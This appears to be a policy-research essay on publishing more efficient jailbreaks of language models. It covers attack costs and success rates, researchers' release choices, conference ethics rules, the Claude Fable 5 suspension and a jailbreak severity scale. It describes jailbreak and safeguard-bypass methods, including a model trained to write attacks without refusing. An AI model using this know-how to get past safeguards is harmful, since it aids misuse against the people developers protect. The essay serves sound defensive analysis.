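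The average covers every order in which the developer could add the attacks, and S is the set of attacks added before a. Suppose that two versions of one attack each raise the score from 0.2 to 0.6, and that using both still gives 0.6. Each version adds 0.4 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so its average contribution is 0.2. Instead of this average, someone deciding whether to publish the newer version needs to know how much it adds to the attacks already public, which is nothing if the older version is among them.

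Ten attacks form 1,024 sets, and each set would require building and testing a separate defence. Zhou and colleagues therefore tested a sample of sets and trained a small model to predict the scores for the rest. After training on 150 sets, the model's predictions for other sets had a correlation of 0.91 with the measured scores.

One study compared ten types of attack on Llama 3, using a defence that shows the model examples of attacks before each conversation. An attack's success rate correlated only weakly with its usefulness to the defence (rank correlation 0.215). The most successful type broke the undefended model 62% of the time but ranked seventh in usefulness, while role-play never broke that model but ranked second. This suggests that the success rates reported in attack papers have little bearing on what defenders gain. But the evidence is thin, because ten types are too few to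 estimate a correlation reliably and the usefulness scores were close together, with 0.904 for the top type and 0.846 for the seventh.

In another experiment, on Mistral's small Ministral 3 model, Zhou and colleagues looked for the best sets of two and four attacks. The score gave 80% of the weight to resisting attacks and 20% to answering harmless requests. With no defence, the model scored 0.20.

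| How the attacks were chosen | Score with two attacks | Score with four attacks |
|---|---|---|
| At random (average of five sets) | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| Highest success rates | 0.57 | 0.86 |
| A-MESS | 0.85 | 0.94 |

The best two attacks provided 88% as much improvement as the best four, and adding poorly chosen attacks may have made the defence worse. If this setting is typical, most new attack papers contribute little to safety training, and a developer with a good selection of old attacks needs few new ones.

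The experiments used small models, and both comparisons relied on examples in the prompt, which is a weaker defence than retraining. Zhou and colleagues also compared different types of attack rather than older and newer versions of the same one. Two versions of one attack probably overlap more than two types do, so publishing an efficiency improvement should help defenders less than these scores suggest. Nobody appears to have measured this.

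Defenders might eventually not need attacks for training. *Steering Beyond the Support* describes a defence that simulates what a jailbreak does inside a model, without examples or knowledge of jailbreak methods. If defences like this hold up against adaptive attackers, new attacks will be useful to defenders mainly as tests.

### Detecting attacks in use

Defenders can study a published tool to learn what to look for, which they can't do with code an attacker keeps private. Litvak turned the code of free attack tools into signatures for scanners. In June 2020, Intezer searched for malware that used one free library and found many samples from the Lazarus group that other scanners had almost entirely missed.

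The objection that most companies cannot use new signatures is weaker for hosted models, because the developer can look for attacks on everyone's behalf.

Detection helps less against attacks such as PAIR, whose prompts read like ordinary sentences. Nasr and colleagues think filters are still worth having because they stop some unsophisticated attackers. Such attackers are also the most likely to copy a public attack unchanged, so a developer who updates its filter to catch a packaged tool's output may stop many of the tool's users. The benefit is smaller if the developer already blocks the original attack and the new version produces similar text.

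### Pressure on developers to repair

Evidence from software is mixed on whether embarrassment makes companies act, as supporters of publication often expect it to. Organisations fixed flaws slightly more slowly when exploit code was published before the patch. Players of Tensor Trust often changed their defences after a successful attack, but only if they returned to the game and noticed it.

Anthropic repaired Claude Fable 5 quickly in June 2026, but it was under exceptional pressure. The jailbreak had prompted US export controls, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026), and few papers have consequences on that scale.

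An efficiency improvement adds pressure on a developer to fix a flaw mainly when the developer has dismissed the original attack as impractical. A company can reasonably leave a flaw alone if exploiting it takes a week of expert work and a room full of processors, but that would be harder to justify if someone showed that exploiting it costs $10. The developer could learn this from a private demonstration, though, so publication becomes necessary only if the developer ignores that demonstration. If the original attack was already cheap, as with the $58 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, making it cheaper is unlikely to persuade a developer who has not acted so far.

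### Cheaper testing for groups with little money

University groups and small non-profits also test models, and some improvements save them a lot of time. *CoFiBreak* (2026) describes a program that generates an attack in 0.05 seconds, compared with 7.62 seconds for an earlier method. Generating 10,000 attacks one after another would take about eight minutes instead of 21 hours. These times do not include training the program.

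Published attacks can also let a small group test a model without running the attack methods itself. *Jailbreak Distillation* (Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, 2025) turns the output of existing attacks into a safety test that evaluators can easily update. However, sharing such a test more widely also gives more people its prompts.

Defenders often save little money. At the prices in the earlier comparison of attacks on small open-weight models, 10,000 requests would cost at most about $800 with GCG and under $100 with the other methods. Testing a large hosted model costs more, and testers have to repeat the work whenever the developer changes the model.

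Testers resemble the high-volume user in the earlier worked example. An author who wants to help them without bringing in new attackers would therefore do better to reduce the cost of each attempt than to package the attack. Established attackers who work at high volume would save money too.

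## What do authors release, and what do conferences require of them?

Researchers who improve an attack have to decide whether to release a description, the code, a finished tool or the prompts. They usually explain the decision in a short ethics statement. Conferences have rules about both the statement and what authors must share.

### How authors justify publication

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced GCG, the automated search, in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. They released the code and argued that the techniques were easy to implement, that similar ones had already appeared, and that any dedicated team would eventually find them. They judged the added harm to be small "for the time being" because hand-written jailbreaks were already circulating widely, but expected the risks to grow as people relied more on language models. Before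 publishing, they shared their results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, and they left the full prompts out of the paper.

Their judgement of the harm in 2023 looks reasonable, because anyone who wanted a forbidden answer could copy a prompt for free, while a GCG search took far more time and computing power. But they made that judgement only "for the time being", and nobody can recall the code once models become more dangerous.

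There is less support for the claim that any dedicated team would find the attack. Zou and colleagues ask why nobody had built it before, given how little they changed in existing methods. They answer that earlier researchers had mostly attacked simpler systems, such as programs that classify text. If so, the attack was easy to find, but few people had been looking for it.

A 2024 paper introducing a benchmark for grading jailbroken answers made a simpler argument. It considered publishing its comparison of 37 jailbreaks on three models low-risk because every technique was already public. However, most of the 37 did poorly and a few did very well, so the ranking saves an attacker from wasting time on the bad ones. The paper acknowledged this, and also that an attacker could build its automatic grader into a search program, which would then recognise its successes more accurately. This could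 make many existing attacks more efficient, but the paper did not test by how much.

*ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) tested three leading models in 15 conversations, four of which ended in a jailbreak. Owiredu-Ashley withheld the successful prompts because their exact wording could help attackers without adding much to research, but offered the full materials to researchers on request. Owiredu-Ashley did not tell the three developers about the jailbreaks before publication, reasoning that the general approaches were well known and the tests had revealed no new technical vulnerability.

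Owiredu-Ashley lists a 70-billion-parameter model trained to write attacks among the released material. GPT-4 had refused about 85% of requests to write attacks in preliminary tests, and the new model was meant to avoid those refusals. Owiredu-Ashley withheld the four successful prompts, which would have stopped working soonest, but released a longer-lasting tool that readers with enough computing power can use to generate new ones. The practical effect may still be small, because the model was unreliable. In early trials with long conversations, it stopped pursuing its objective and began thanking the target for its insights.

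Notifying nobody is harder to defend, because a private report could have helped developers and would have given attackers nothing. Three of the four jailbreaks worked on the first attempt. A developer may know the general approach without knowing that a particular wording gets past its current model, and Peng and colleagues showed that a filter can learn a lot from a single example.

Another researcher started from the same premise but withheld the attack. In September 2025, while producing training data for programs that monitor AI systems, the researcher turned one of the prompts into a universal jailbreak with a few hours of changes. The literature already described every technique in it. In tests on 23 models, the prompt succeeded on at least 84% of harmful requests to the nine most vulnerable, though recent Anthropic models resisted it completely. The researcher tried to report the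 jailbreak to every affected developer, and in 2026 published the results and a general description without the prompt. The researcher treated the lack of new techniques as a reason to publish the description, but not as a reason to publish the combination or leave developers uninformed.

### When every part is public

The argument that every part was public depends on the parts being easy to combine. GCG is a counterexample, and it comes from a paper that makes this argument. Zou and colleagues write that its elements already existed in very similar forms, and that combining them carefully made the attack reliable. Their search method differs from the closest earlier one only by what they call a "seemingly minor change", but in a test on a small open-weight model, GCG produced the required text in 88% of cases and the earlier method in 25%. If attempts were independent, the average number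 needed per success would fall from four to just over one.

Readers also can't tell from a list of parts which ones matter. The researcher who found the universal jailbreak tested it by removing its components one at a time. Removing one lowered the success rate on one model by 98 percentage points, while removing another made no difference on any model.

Finding a good combination can also take a lot of work. The 67 techniques that Timm and colleagues tested can form almost 48,000 sets of three. Publishing a working combination would save attackers roughly the cost of finding one, which Timm and colleagues put at about $58 for Grok 4.5 but more than $14,000 for Claude Fable 5. The saving would be at least 240 times as large for Fable 5, even if every part of the combination was already public for both models.

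Authors would have a better argument if they compared their whole attack with another whole attack. If a finished public attack already works about as well on the same models for the same effort, a new one adds little. A similar argument could apply to the 2024 benchmark, because each of its 37 jailbreaks was a complete attack that someone had already published. The benchmark added the ranking and the grader.

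### What researchers release in practice

*Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2026) surveys 54 papers from 2023 to 2026 that present AI agents for breaking into computer systems, and records what each paper reports about ethics, safety measures and release. These agents are hacking tools, not jailbreaks, but they are a useful comparison because, as Happe and Cito observe, most of them automate known attacks instead of discovering new vulnerabilities.

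| What the authors reported | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Possible misuse of the work | 31 | 57% |
| Release of the source code | 21 | 39% |
| Attack prompts in the paper, but no full code | 6 | 11% |
| Code withheld or restricted for security reasons | 4 | 7% |
| Nothing about availability | 23 | 43% |
| A concrete countermeasure against misuse | 8 | 15% |
| A concrete countermeasure or general advice to defenders | 18 | 33% |

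Even the 15% is generous, because Happe and Cito count withholding the code as a countermeasure, and four of the eight papers qualify only for that reason. The other four gave defenders advice specific to AI attackers, as opposed to general advice such as keeping systems well secured. By contrast, 91% of all the papers described how the researchers stopped the agent from causing damage during the experiment. Those precautions protect the laboratory and its surroundings, but someone who downloads the agent can remove them.

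Papers that mentioned possible misuse were more likely to release code or prompts. Of the papers that released either, 70% mentioned misuse, compared with 44% of the others. Perhaps authors who planned a release felt more obliged to discuss it. Only two of the 54 papers noted that better models would make the tool more dangerous.

In 39 papers, the authors justified their work by citing a shortage of security testers or a wish to make security testing available to more people. The ease of use they counted as a benefit also adds to the risk, because an agent that lets a less skilled person test a system also lets a less skilled person attack one.

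Nine papers described getting past a model's safeguards to make the agent work, and none reported telling the model's developer. In three other papers, researchers contacted developers, but about dangerous capabilities they had seen. Happe and Cito conclude that researchers regard such bypasses as a by-product not worth reporting.

The survey covers only what authors wrote down, and some may have informed a developer without mentioning it. One of the two researchers did most of the classifying, with two AI models as a check. Most of the papers predate the rules that security conferences introduced for 2026, so the figures describe what authors did before those rules rather than violations of them.

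### What conferences ask about ethics

NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, requires a checklist with every submission. Reviewers can flag a paper that may violate its code of ethics, and separate ethics reviewers then comment on it. Under the handbook from NeurIPS (2026), ethics reviewers cannot reject a paper, but the program chairs can in extreme cases, regardless of its scientific quality. Such rejections are rare. In its call for ethics reviewers, NeurIPS (2026) describes the process as neither disciplinary nor punitive and reserves rejection for gross violations. In past cases it invited the authors to revise and resubmit.

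Other AI conferences rely on similar self-assessment. ICML, another large machine learning conference, asked authors in its 2024 guidelines whether they had discussed negative effects on society, including harm through misuse. ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions for the main language processing conferences, uses a checklist that asks authors to discuss positive or negative effects, and it tells reviewers to take the answers into account. Its *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* explains that from 2025 the answers become public when a paper is accepted, and that misleading answers can lead to rejection without review.

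Security conferences demand more. USENIX Security, a leading one, requires authors to analyse everyone their work might affect. *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025), written to help with this task, lists disclosing tools and methods to malicious people as one of the harms research can cause. Authors must also attest that their plans for after publication are ethical, according to the copy of the call for papers in IEEE's *USENIX Security 2026*. Happe and Cito compared the 2026 rules of six security conferences. The table compares two of these conferences with NeurIPS.

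| | NeurIPS | USENIX Security | IEEE Security and Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics statement | Checklist | Separate section | Separate section |
| Weighing of benefits and harms | Authors discuss both | Required, with an explicit decision to proceed | Required in some cases or encouraged |
| Measures to reduce harm | Suggested | Required, or a list of the risks that remain | Required in some cases or encouraged |
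| Telling the system's owner | For papers that expose a security vulnerability | When authors find a vulnerability | When authors find a vulnerability |
| Rejection on ethical grounds | In extreme cases | Possible for an inadequate statement | Possible for non-compliance |

The rules on telling the owner depend on whether the paper exposes a vulnerability. An efficiency improvement exposes no new one, so its authors can conclude, as Owiredu-Ashley did, that they have nobody to tell. Happe and Cito expect the same for hacking agents that automate old attacks. They recommend that authors also report any bypass of a model's safeguards, even if the technique is not new, and give developers time to respond before the details are widely known.

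None of the rules described here requires authors to state how much easier their work makes an attack. The analysis for USENIX Security comes closest, since a careful author would count potential victims among the people affected and ask whether the paper puts more of them at risk. But an author could write about victims in general without mentioning that an attack that took a week now takes ten minutes. Happe and Cito similarly doubt that the rules will lead authors to do more about the danger, because the rules mainly require authors to document it.

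Conferences also have limited power over what reaches attackers. NeurIPS lets authors post a paper online before or during review, so an attack may have been public for months when an ethics reviewer first reads about it. Authors can choose to make a rejected paper public on the conference's reviewing site. Rejection denies authors the prestige of the conference, which may influence what they release next time, but an attack they have already posted stays public.

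### The NeurIPS question on safeguards

The 2026 NeurIPS checklist contains one question about releasing dangerous material safely. NeurIPS asks whether the paper describes safeguards for releasing "data or models that have a high risk for misuse", and gives language models, image generators and scraped datasets as examples. Authors answer yes, no or not applicable, and justify their answer in one or two sentences. "Not applicable" means that the paper poses no such risks.

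The question doesn't cover code. An author who turns a public jailbreak into a program that anyone can install, and releases no data or model, can answer "not applicable" and be correct under the question's wording. Oddly, an author would have to describe safeguards for releasing a file of 10,000 jailbreak prompts, which is data, but not for releasing a program like CoFiBreak, which is code and can generate as many prompts within minutes. Similarly, the question would cover Owiredu-Ashley's attacking model but not a script that uses somebody else's model to do the same work.

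Two other parts of the checklist partly fill the gap. In the question on broader impacts, NeurIPS asks about negative effects, including deliberate misuse, and wants authors to point out any direct path from their work to a harmful application. A jailbreak program clearly has such a path. However, a sentence admitting the danger is enough for a "yes", and NeurIPS says only that authors "could" discuss ways to reduce it, such as restricting release or publishing defences along with attacks.

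The guidance on that question was plainly not written with attacks in mind. Authors need not mention that a generic method for training neural networks could help people make deepfakes faster. That exemption is sensible for generic methods, but someone who has sped up a jailbreak might wrongly apply it to their own work, which has one obvious use. NeurIPS also lists "improving the efficiency and accessibility of ML" among possible ways to reduce harm, but making a jailbreak more efficient and accessible increases harm.

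The question on computing resources is the closest to one about cost. Authors should report the hardware, memory and running time for each experiment, so a reviewer could often estimate what an attack costs per success. NeurIPS asks for these figures so that others can repeat the experiment. Nobody has to compare them with the cost of earlier attacks or consider who could now afford to run the new one.

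Adding "code" to the safeguards question would close the most obvious gap, but it might not change much. A "no" or "not applicable" is generally not a reason for rejection, and NeurIPS accepts that many papers need no safeguards. Reviewers who disagree with an answer can still flag the paper, but they have to notice the problem first, and "not applicable" does little to draw their attention to it.

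### Rules that favour openness

The same conferences also want authors to share their work. In its code of ethics, NeurIPS calls for controlled access to high-risk models and for disclosure of vulnerabilities to system owners. It also asks authors to give others what they need to examine released material and reproduce the results. The code does not explain what to do when these aims conflict.

NeurIPS allows authors to withhold code, and reviewers cannot reject a paper merely for that unless the code is central to the contribution, as with a new open-source benchmark. But authors who present a new algorithm should make clear how to reproduce it, even if they withhold the code. An attacker with an AI system that can turn a paper into a working attack may need little more than that description.

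USENIX Security is stricter and requires authors to share their artefacts, meaning the code, data and other material behind the paper. In its 2026 call for artefacts, USENIX says it will reject papers, even conditionally accepted ones, if authors do not share their artefacts openly and have no satisfactory reason. Ethical concerns can sometimes be a satisfactory reason, and USENIX gives zero-day exploits as an example. Authors who withhold one item must still release the rest. secartifacts' *Ethics and open science policy*, a shorter account of the same policy, leaves out the exception and describes rejection as immediate, so an author who read only that page could easily conclude that withholding anything was forbidden.

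An efficiency improvement fits the exception poorly. A zero-day exploit is dangerous because nobody has had a chance to fix the flaw, whereas a faster version of a public jailbreak uses a weakness that is already known. The author may also have written in the ethics section that the work contains nothing new, which excuses the author from telling developers but also weakens the case for keeping the code private. To justify withholding the code, the author would have to argue that the attack is dangerous because it is easy to use, and the conference does not ask about that.

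Openness rules can also make an attack easier to use. NeurIPS asks for instructions that give the exact command and software environment needed to reproduce the results, and USENIX has a committee that evaluates each submitted artefact. Authors who meet these standards turn rough research code into something a stranger can install and run. This is good practice for most research, but when the code is an attack, it does part of the packaging that unskilled attackers cannot do themselves.

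Still, there is a strong case for letting others check attack papers. Reported success rates depend heavily on the number of attempts and the judge that scores them. If authors kept all their code private, exaggerated claims would be harder to expose, and developers might spend time on attacks that hardly work.

A conference could have reviewers confirm that an attack works as claimed and then let the authors publish the results without the code. NeurIPS tells reviewers to keep submitted code confidential and use it only for the review. USENIX expects artefacts during the review, or an explanation of why they are unavailable, according to its call for papers. Under this arrangement, later researchers would have to trust the reviewers, and those who wanted to build on the attack would need another way to get the code.

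### Comparing the release options

Authors can release everything, publish only a description, wait, or give the code to people they have vetted. Each choice holds back different attackers.

| Option | What attackers get | What other researchers lose | Where it makes most sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full code | A program they can run | Nothing | An equally easy attack is already public |
| Description only | A method they have to rebuild | Time, and some certainty about the results | The attack is complicated to build |
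| Delay | Everything, but later | A few months | A developer can fix the weakness in the meantime |
| Vetted access | Nothing at first, unless a copy leaks | Access for people without the right contacts | Few people need the code |

The case for releasing full code is strongest when the code saves attackers almost no work. This depends on what attackers can already run, so authors can't assume it of every improvement to a public attack. If the original attack exists only as a paper and some disorganized scripts, a polished program helps attackers considerably, even if its success rate is the same.

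Leaving out the code mainly stops people who depend on finished tools, since AI systems can rebuild simple attacks from the paper. Authors can make rebuilding harder by also leaving out details, but this makes the paper less reproducible, and NeurIPS warns that reviewers will view an experimental paper unfavorably if others cannot reproduce it.

Delaying publication prevents more harm if the developer fixes the weakness in the meantime. In the earlier example, an improvement leads to 220 additional harmful uses a month, and attackers would have discovered it on their own after six months. Publishing immediately therefore adds 1,320 harmful uses. If the authors wait three months, only three months of early access remain, and the number falls to 660. If they also tell the developer of a hosted model, and the developer fixes the weakness before publication, the number falls close to zero. With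 an open-weight model, the delay still halves the number, but existing copies stay vulnerable however long the authors wait.

Conference review takes months, so authors could report an attack to developers when they submit the paper and publish nothing until the conference accepts it. They would lose little except the chance to announce their result first, but that chance matters a good deal to researchers in a crowded field and is one reason they post papers early.

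Vetted access lets approved researchers use the code without making it public. The technical means exist, since restricted access is one of the features NeurIPS compares when it advises authors where to host datasets. Deciding who qualifies is harder. Owiredu-Ashley has to assess each request alone and, like any individual researcher, has little ability to check a stranger's identity or purpose. Happe and Cito raise a related problem, which is that when developers screen users of hacking capabilities, choosing who gets access raises questions of fairness. A researcher at a well-known university will probably get approval more easily than an equally honest one working alone.

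Authors could combine these options by reporting an improvement privately, waiting for a fix, publishing the method and results, and giving the code only to people who test models. An author who wants to help testers but not beginners would get most of the benefit this way. This is less useful when the attack is simple, because a skilled reader can rebuild it from the published method.

### A test based on effort

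In October 2026, Maple and colleagues proposed a release test for MLCommons based on whether a release significantly reduces the effort, expertise or resources someone needs to exploit a weakness. The conference rules do not cover this. Novelty does not matter under the test, so an author could not pass by showing that every part was already public.

The test would classify parts of a single paper differently. Owiredu-Ashley's success rates and comparisons of judges document a weakness. The successful prompts would reduce the effort of an attack, and the model that writes new ones might too, depending on how well it works. A ranking of public jailbreaks is harder to classify because evaluators want it, but it also saves attackers some trial and error. Maple and colleagues avoided the problem by leaving such details out of their report.

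That choice has a price, because an outsider cannot easily check whether a different judge or better-chosen attacks would have changed their results.

The meaning of "significantly" also depends on the baseline and the attacker. Halving the cost of a universal jailbreak matters much more when it costs $14,000 than when it costs $58. A program might cost more to run than the original attack but require less expertise, so people who could never have used the original could use it.

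Conferences could adopt the test by asking authors what their attack costs, what the cheapest comparable public attack costs, and what skill each one requires. Most researchers who make an attack more efficient have already measured the costs, because the saving is their main result. They seldom measure skill, so reviewers would have to judge it from the released material. USENIX would also need to state that a large reduction in effort can be a satisfactory reason for withholding code. Otherwise, authors who answered honestly could still have their paper rejected for not sharing it.

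## How do AI developers and governments rate attacks that are already public?

In June 2026 the US government and Anthropic disagreed about how dangerous a jailbreak is if it only gets a model to do what other public models already do. The dispute took Claude Fable 5 offline for more than two weeks. Anthropic then drafted a scale for rating jailbreaks. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new scores zero on this scale, however well it works.

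### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use on June 9. It also gave a small number of trusted partners Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Amazon researchers then found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

On June 12 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep both models from foreign nationals anywhere in the world. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order gave no details of the security concern.

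*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a commentary from the Washington think tank CNAS, gives part of the government's case. It reports that within days of the release, officials heard that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken the model and apparently obtained information useful for cyberattacks. The administration described its source as a "highly credible trusted partner". It issued the order after Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access. The order was the first US use of export controls to restrict an AI model.

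Anthropic replied that the jailbreak added nothing to what attackers could already do. It said the technique amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix the flaws. It also said that the vulnerabilities in the demonstration it saw were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any jailbreak. When Anthropic later tested this on the Amazon report, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities. Every model tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration.

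Anthropic stood to benefit from that result, though anyone with the Amazon report could repeat the comparison. It is less clear whether other models were the right baseline. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 can find and exploit vulnerabilities better than any other model, and that only the safeguards keep Fable 5's users from the same abilities. A jailbreak that unlocks something harmless today could be a sign that the safeguards will also fail on something dangerous.

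Anthropic answered that it had set Fable 5's filters to block many requests that are probably harmless. A jailbreak can get into this "safety margin" without getting past it, and Anthropic says the Amazon technique did only that. The exploit code fits this account less well, because Anthropic's list of what the filters should block puts exploit development in a high-risk category. Anthropic treats finding a vulnerability as low-risk if other models can already find it, but the list has no such exception for exploit development.

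The severity of the jailbreak may not have been the only issue. Willison (2026) quotes a news report in which a source familiar with the administration's thinking said the solution might be an "attitude fix", so that nobody felt dismissed. The government lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic had trained a filter against the technique, and Fable 5 returned the next day. These events therefore don't show whether the argument about other models would have been enough by itself.

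The US government's next decision was different. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on July 9, rates the company's new flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as "High" capability in both cybersecurity and biology. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a security policy newsletter, reports that the model went public as the government lifted its restrictions on access, although UK AISI had found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks within hours. A universal jailbreak is normally more serious than a narrow one. Officials may have had good reasons to treat the two models differently, but a developer could not have predicted the outcome from the type of jailbreak.

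Officials also can't decide such cases by asking whether a model has a working jailbreak, because nearly every model has some. 0DIN's *One jailbreak made headlines. We already had 11* reports that, of the jailbreaks the company had already catalogued, 130 worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The Fable 5 figure is a minimum because the suspension cut the testing short. 0DIN offers a scanner for such tests, so it benefits from the finding that no model is safe. The counts still suggest that most known jailbreaks, but not all, stop working as safeguards improve. They don't show how much harm the 11 that worked on Fable 5 could do.

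### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

When the controls ended, Anthropic outlined a scale for answering that question, and it published a fuller draft in early July. It developed the scale, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. An assessor scores each jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
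| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Other tools or weaker models can do the same | It produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | How many targets and tasks it works on | One vulnerability | Many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
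| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get the technique | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

The first axis, capability gain, depends on how much hacking expertise the model's answers supply. The third, ease of weaponisation, depends on how good the attacker must be at using language models.

The assessor adds up the scores and converts the total into a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Otherwise the assessor can raise the calculated level but not lower it. Reasons to raise it include that the weakness will take a long time to fix, or that the jailbreak and other unfixed ones are more dangerous when combined.

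According to *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026), Anthropic gives a publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safeguards for many kinds of attack as an example of its highest rating, CJS-4, and getting a model to explain a common database attack already in ordinary tutorials as an example of its lowest, CJS-0.

On this scale, a jailbreak is less severe if the capability it unlocks is already public, because it adds little and so has a lower capability gain, but more severe if the jailbreak itself is public, because more people can use it and its discoverability rises to the maximum. An author who defends a paper by saying "it was all public anyway" therefore needs to specify whether the capability or the jailbreak was public.

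### How the rating changes over time

Anthropic's Log4Shell example compares three hypothetical jailbreaks that each get a model to find the flaw, two in December 2021 and one today. The model does essentially the same thing each time, but today's jailbreak is rated only CJS-0, even if it is public and works on the first try, because ordinary scanners now find the flaw too.

Assessors also need some discretion. A 2021 jailbreak that could find only Log4Shell would score zero for breadth, which would lower its total. But Anthropic lets an assessor raise the level if a jailbreak finds a critical, hard-to-find flaw in widely used software, even if the jailbreak is narrow or unreliable.

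According to Anthropic's account of the Amazon report, the technique would rate CJS-0 for the same reason as the third jailbreak: weaker models could do everything it unlocked. Anthropic had already made that argument against the government when it helped write the scale, and the argument is decisive under the scale. An official who thought a breach of the safeguards was worrying in itself would probably have chosen a different rule, though that doesn't make this one wrong.

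A jailbreak's rating can also fall without the developer fixing anything. Suppose a jailbreak lets Fable 5 find vulnerabilities that no other public model can find. If three competitors then release equally capable models with weak safeguards, the jailbreak's capability gain drops towards zero, even though it still works and attackers have more ways to do harm than before. Critics of marginal risk have raised this problem of a rising baseline. A rating is therefore useful only with a date and a list of the tools used for comparison.

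### Rating an improved version

The following comparison independently applies the scale to a published jailbreak and a more efficient version of it, a case that Anthropic's examples do not cover. The scores are invented, and the comparison assumes that every axis runs from 0 to 4, as capability gain does. The original jailbreak takes skill and many retries. The improvement is a packaged version that a beginner can run.

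| Axis | Public original | Improved version, kept secret | Improved version, published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Breadth | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Ease of weaponisation | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Discoverability | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 11 | 10 | 14 |

The secret version is the better attack, but it scores 10 to the original's 11 because no attacker can get it. Publishing it raises its score to 14. Attackers already have the original, so the relevant increase is the three points from 11 to 14, not the four from 10. All three come from ease of weaponisation. Whether they change the level depends on where the boundaries between levels fall.

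The comparison also depends on what counts as an existing tool. The table leaves the original jailbreak out of the baseline, so both versions are scored on everything they unlock. If the original counts as a tool attackers already have, the packaged version adds no capability, so scoring stops and it is rated CJS-0 no matter how many beginners can use it. Anthropic's wording permits either reading. Anthropic defines capability gain relative to the tools and information an attacker already has, and its examples of tools include scanners and public exploit frameworks but not other jailbreaks.

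The first reading makes more sense because, under the second, ten small improvements could each score zero while together turning an expert's technique into a program for beginners. But under the first, a trivial variant of a severe public jailbreak would get the same high rating as the original. Rating both versions and reporting the difference, as in the table, avoids both problems.

The scale works well for an old attack that someone has revived. Once a developer has blocked the original wording, it unlocks nothing on the model and rates CJS-0. A new wording that gets through receives a full score of its own. The large difference between the two scores is appropriate because attackers have regained something they had lost.

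The CJS scale handles cost reductions badly. Anthropic defines ease of weaponisation by human effort and skill, so a jailbreak that costs a tenth as much but needs the same skill and number of tries gets the same score. In the earlier worked example, cheaper attempts saved a high-volume attacker far more than packaging did, yet only the packaged version would score higher on the CJS scale. Mitchell reports that a jailbreak can also count as severe if it materially reduces the time or resources needed for a harmful task. That might cover large savings, but none of the four axes measures money.

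Making an attack more reliable may raise its score in some cases but not others. Raising the success rate from one in five to four in five should raise the score, since jailbreaks that work on the first or second try score high under Anthropic's outline. Raising it from one in 10,000 to one in 100 might not, because both rates require many tries, even though an attacker using software to retry would need only a hundredth as many on average.

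The scale may also underrate jailbreaks that mainly help beginners. Anthropic asks whether the answers are useful to experts "and not only novices", and reserves the top score for expert-level output or a significant gain for experts. A packaged jailbreak that helps beginners do routine hacking could therefore score low on capability gain even if thousands of people used it. The scale also leaves out fraud, because it covers only cyber jailbreaks and Anthropic's cyber filters exclude scams without malware. Yet fraud is one of the areas where a cheaper or easier jailbreak is most likely to increase misuse.

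### Other scales and outside criticism

CNAS, writing before Anthropic published its outline, proposed that the US government rate jailbreaks by different criteria:

- universality, meaning how many prompts and fields the jailbreak works on;
- depth, meaning whether it works for one exchange, a longer conversation or a long task that the model carries out by itself;
- unlocks, meaning how dangerous the resulting material is and whether it was already available;
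- diffusion, meaning how many people can obtain or reproduce the jailbreak.

CNAS's diffusion criterion is more informative about improvements than Anthropic's discoverability criterion, because CNAS distinguishes a published technique from a published prompt, while Anthropic gives full marks to any public technique. Turning a paper into a prompt that anyone can copy would therefore raise the CNAS rating. Depth covers another kind of improvement, such as making an attack work on longer tasks. According to CNAS, UK AISI developed a jailbreak for single exchanges with Fable 5 within hours and extended it to long, multi-step tasks within days. That extension could matter more to an attacker than a higher success rate on single questions.

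CNAS also wants the government's AI testing centre and the National Security Agency to reproduce each reported jailbreak and try it on models from across the industry. Officials would then have their own evidence about the baseline, whereas in June they had only one company's report and another company's reply.

0DIN rates jailbreaks on a scale from 0 to 10 to decide which are eligible for its programme. Its *Jailbreak Evaluation* gives 40% of the weight to how many vendors and models a jailbreak affects, and the other 60% to the range of subjects it works on and how dangerous the answers are. The formula has no term for effort or for what attackers could already do, so making an attack take a hundredth of the effort would leave its score unchanged. Getting it to work on three out of four vendors instead of two would add about 0.6 points.

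*Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, an article in the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, compares Anthropic's scale with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. It argues that CVSS became a poor guide to which flaws to fix first because it measures how bad a flaw could be, not whether anyone exploits it. The US cybersecurity agency no longer uses CVSS to set repair deadlines for federal agencies. A newer system estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days, and Resilient Cyber reports that using it can reduce risk by the same amount with an eighth of the repair work.

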